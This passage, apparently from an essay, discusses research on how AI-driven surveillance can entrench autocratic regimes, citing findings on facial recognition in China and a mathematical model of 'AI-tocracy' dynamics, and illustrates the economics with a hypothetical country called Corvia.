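These estimates all assume that the ruler can afford the system and keep improving it. Beraja and colleagues found some support for this assumption in China. According to MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the spread of facial recognition there increased the country's capacity for innovation. The firms that sold to the police became more innovative, and their technology then helped entrench the regime.

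In *AI-tocracy dynamics*, Gomes (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when such a cycle can last. In the model's numerical results, deep autocracy can coexist with fast progress in AI if the government's surveillance extracts data effectively from economic and social life. If the surveillance is ineffective, AI, output and welfare decline as autocracy deepens. The model's inputs are assumed, so the results do not show which path a real country is on. Karpa and colleagues think that in China, political control still harms innovation in general, even if surveillance data helps AI.

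Gomes's condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because frightened people give a government worse data about what they think. In the simplified payout formula, the share of revenue that supporters must receive doesn't depend on total revenue. If Corvia's surveillance worked badly and its economy shrank by half, the 50 scarce experts could still demand 40 per cent of what was left, and the president would have less money for the machines meant to replace everyone else.
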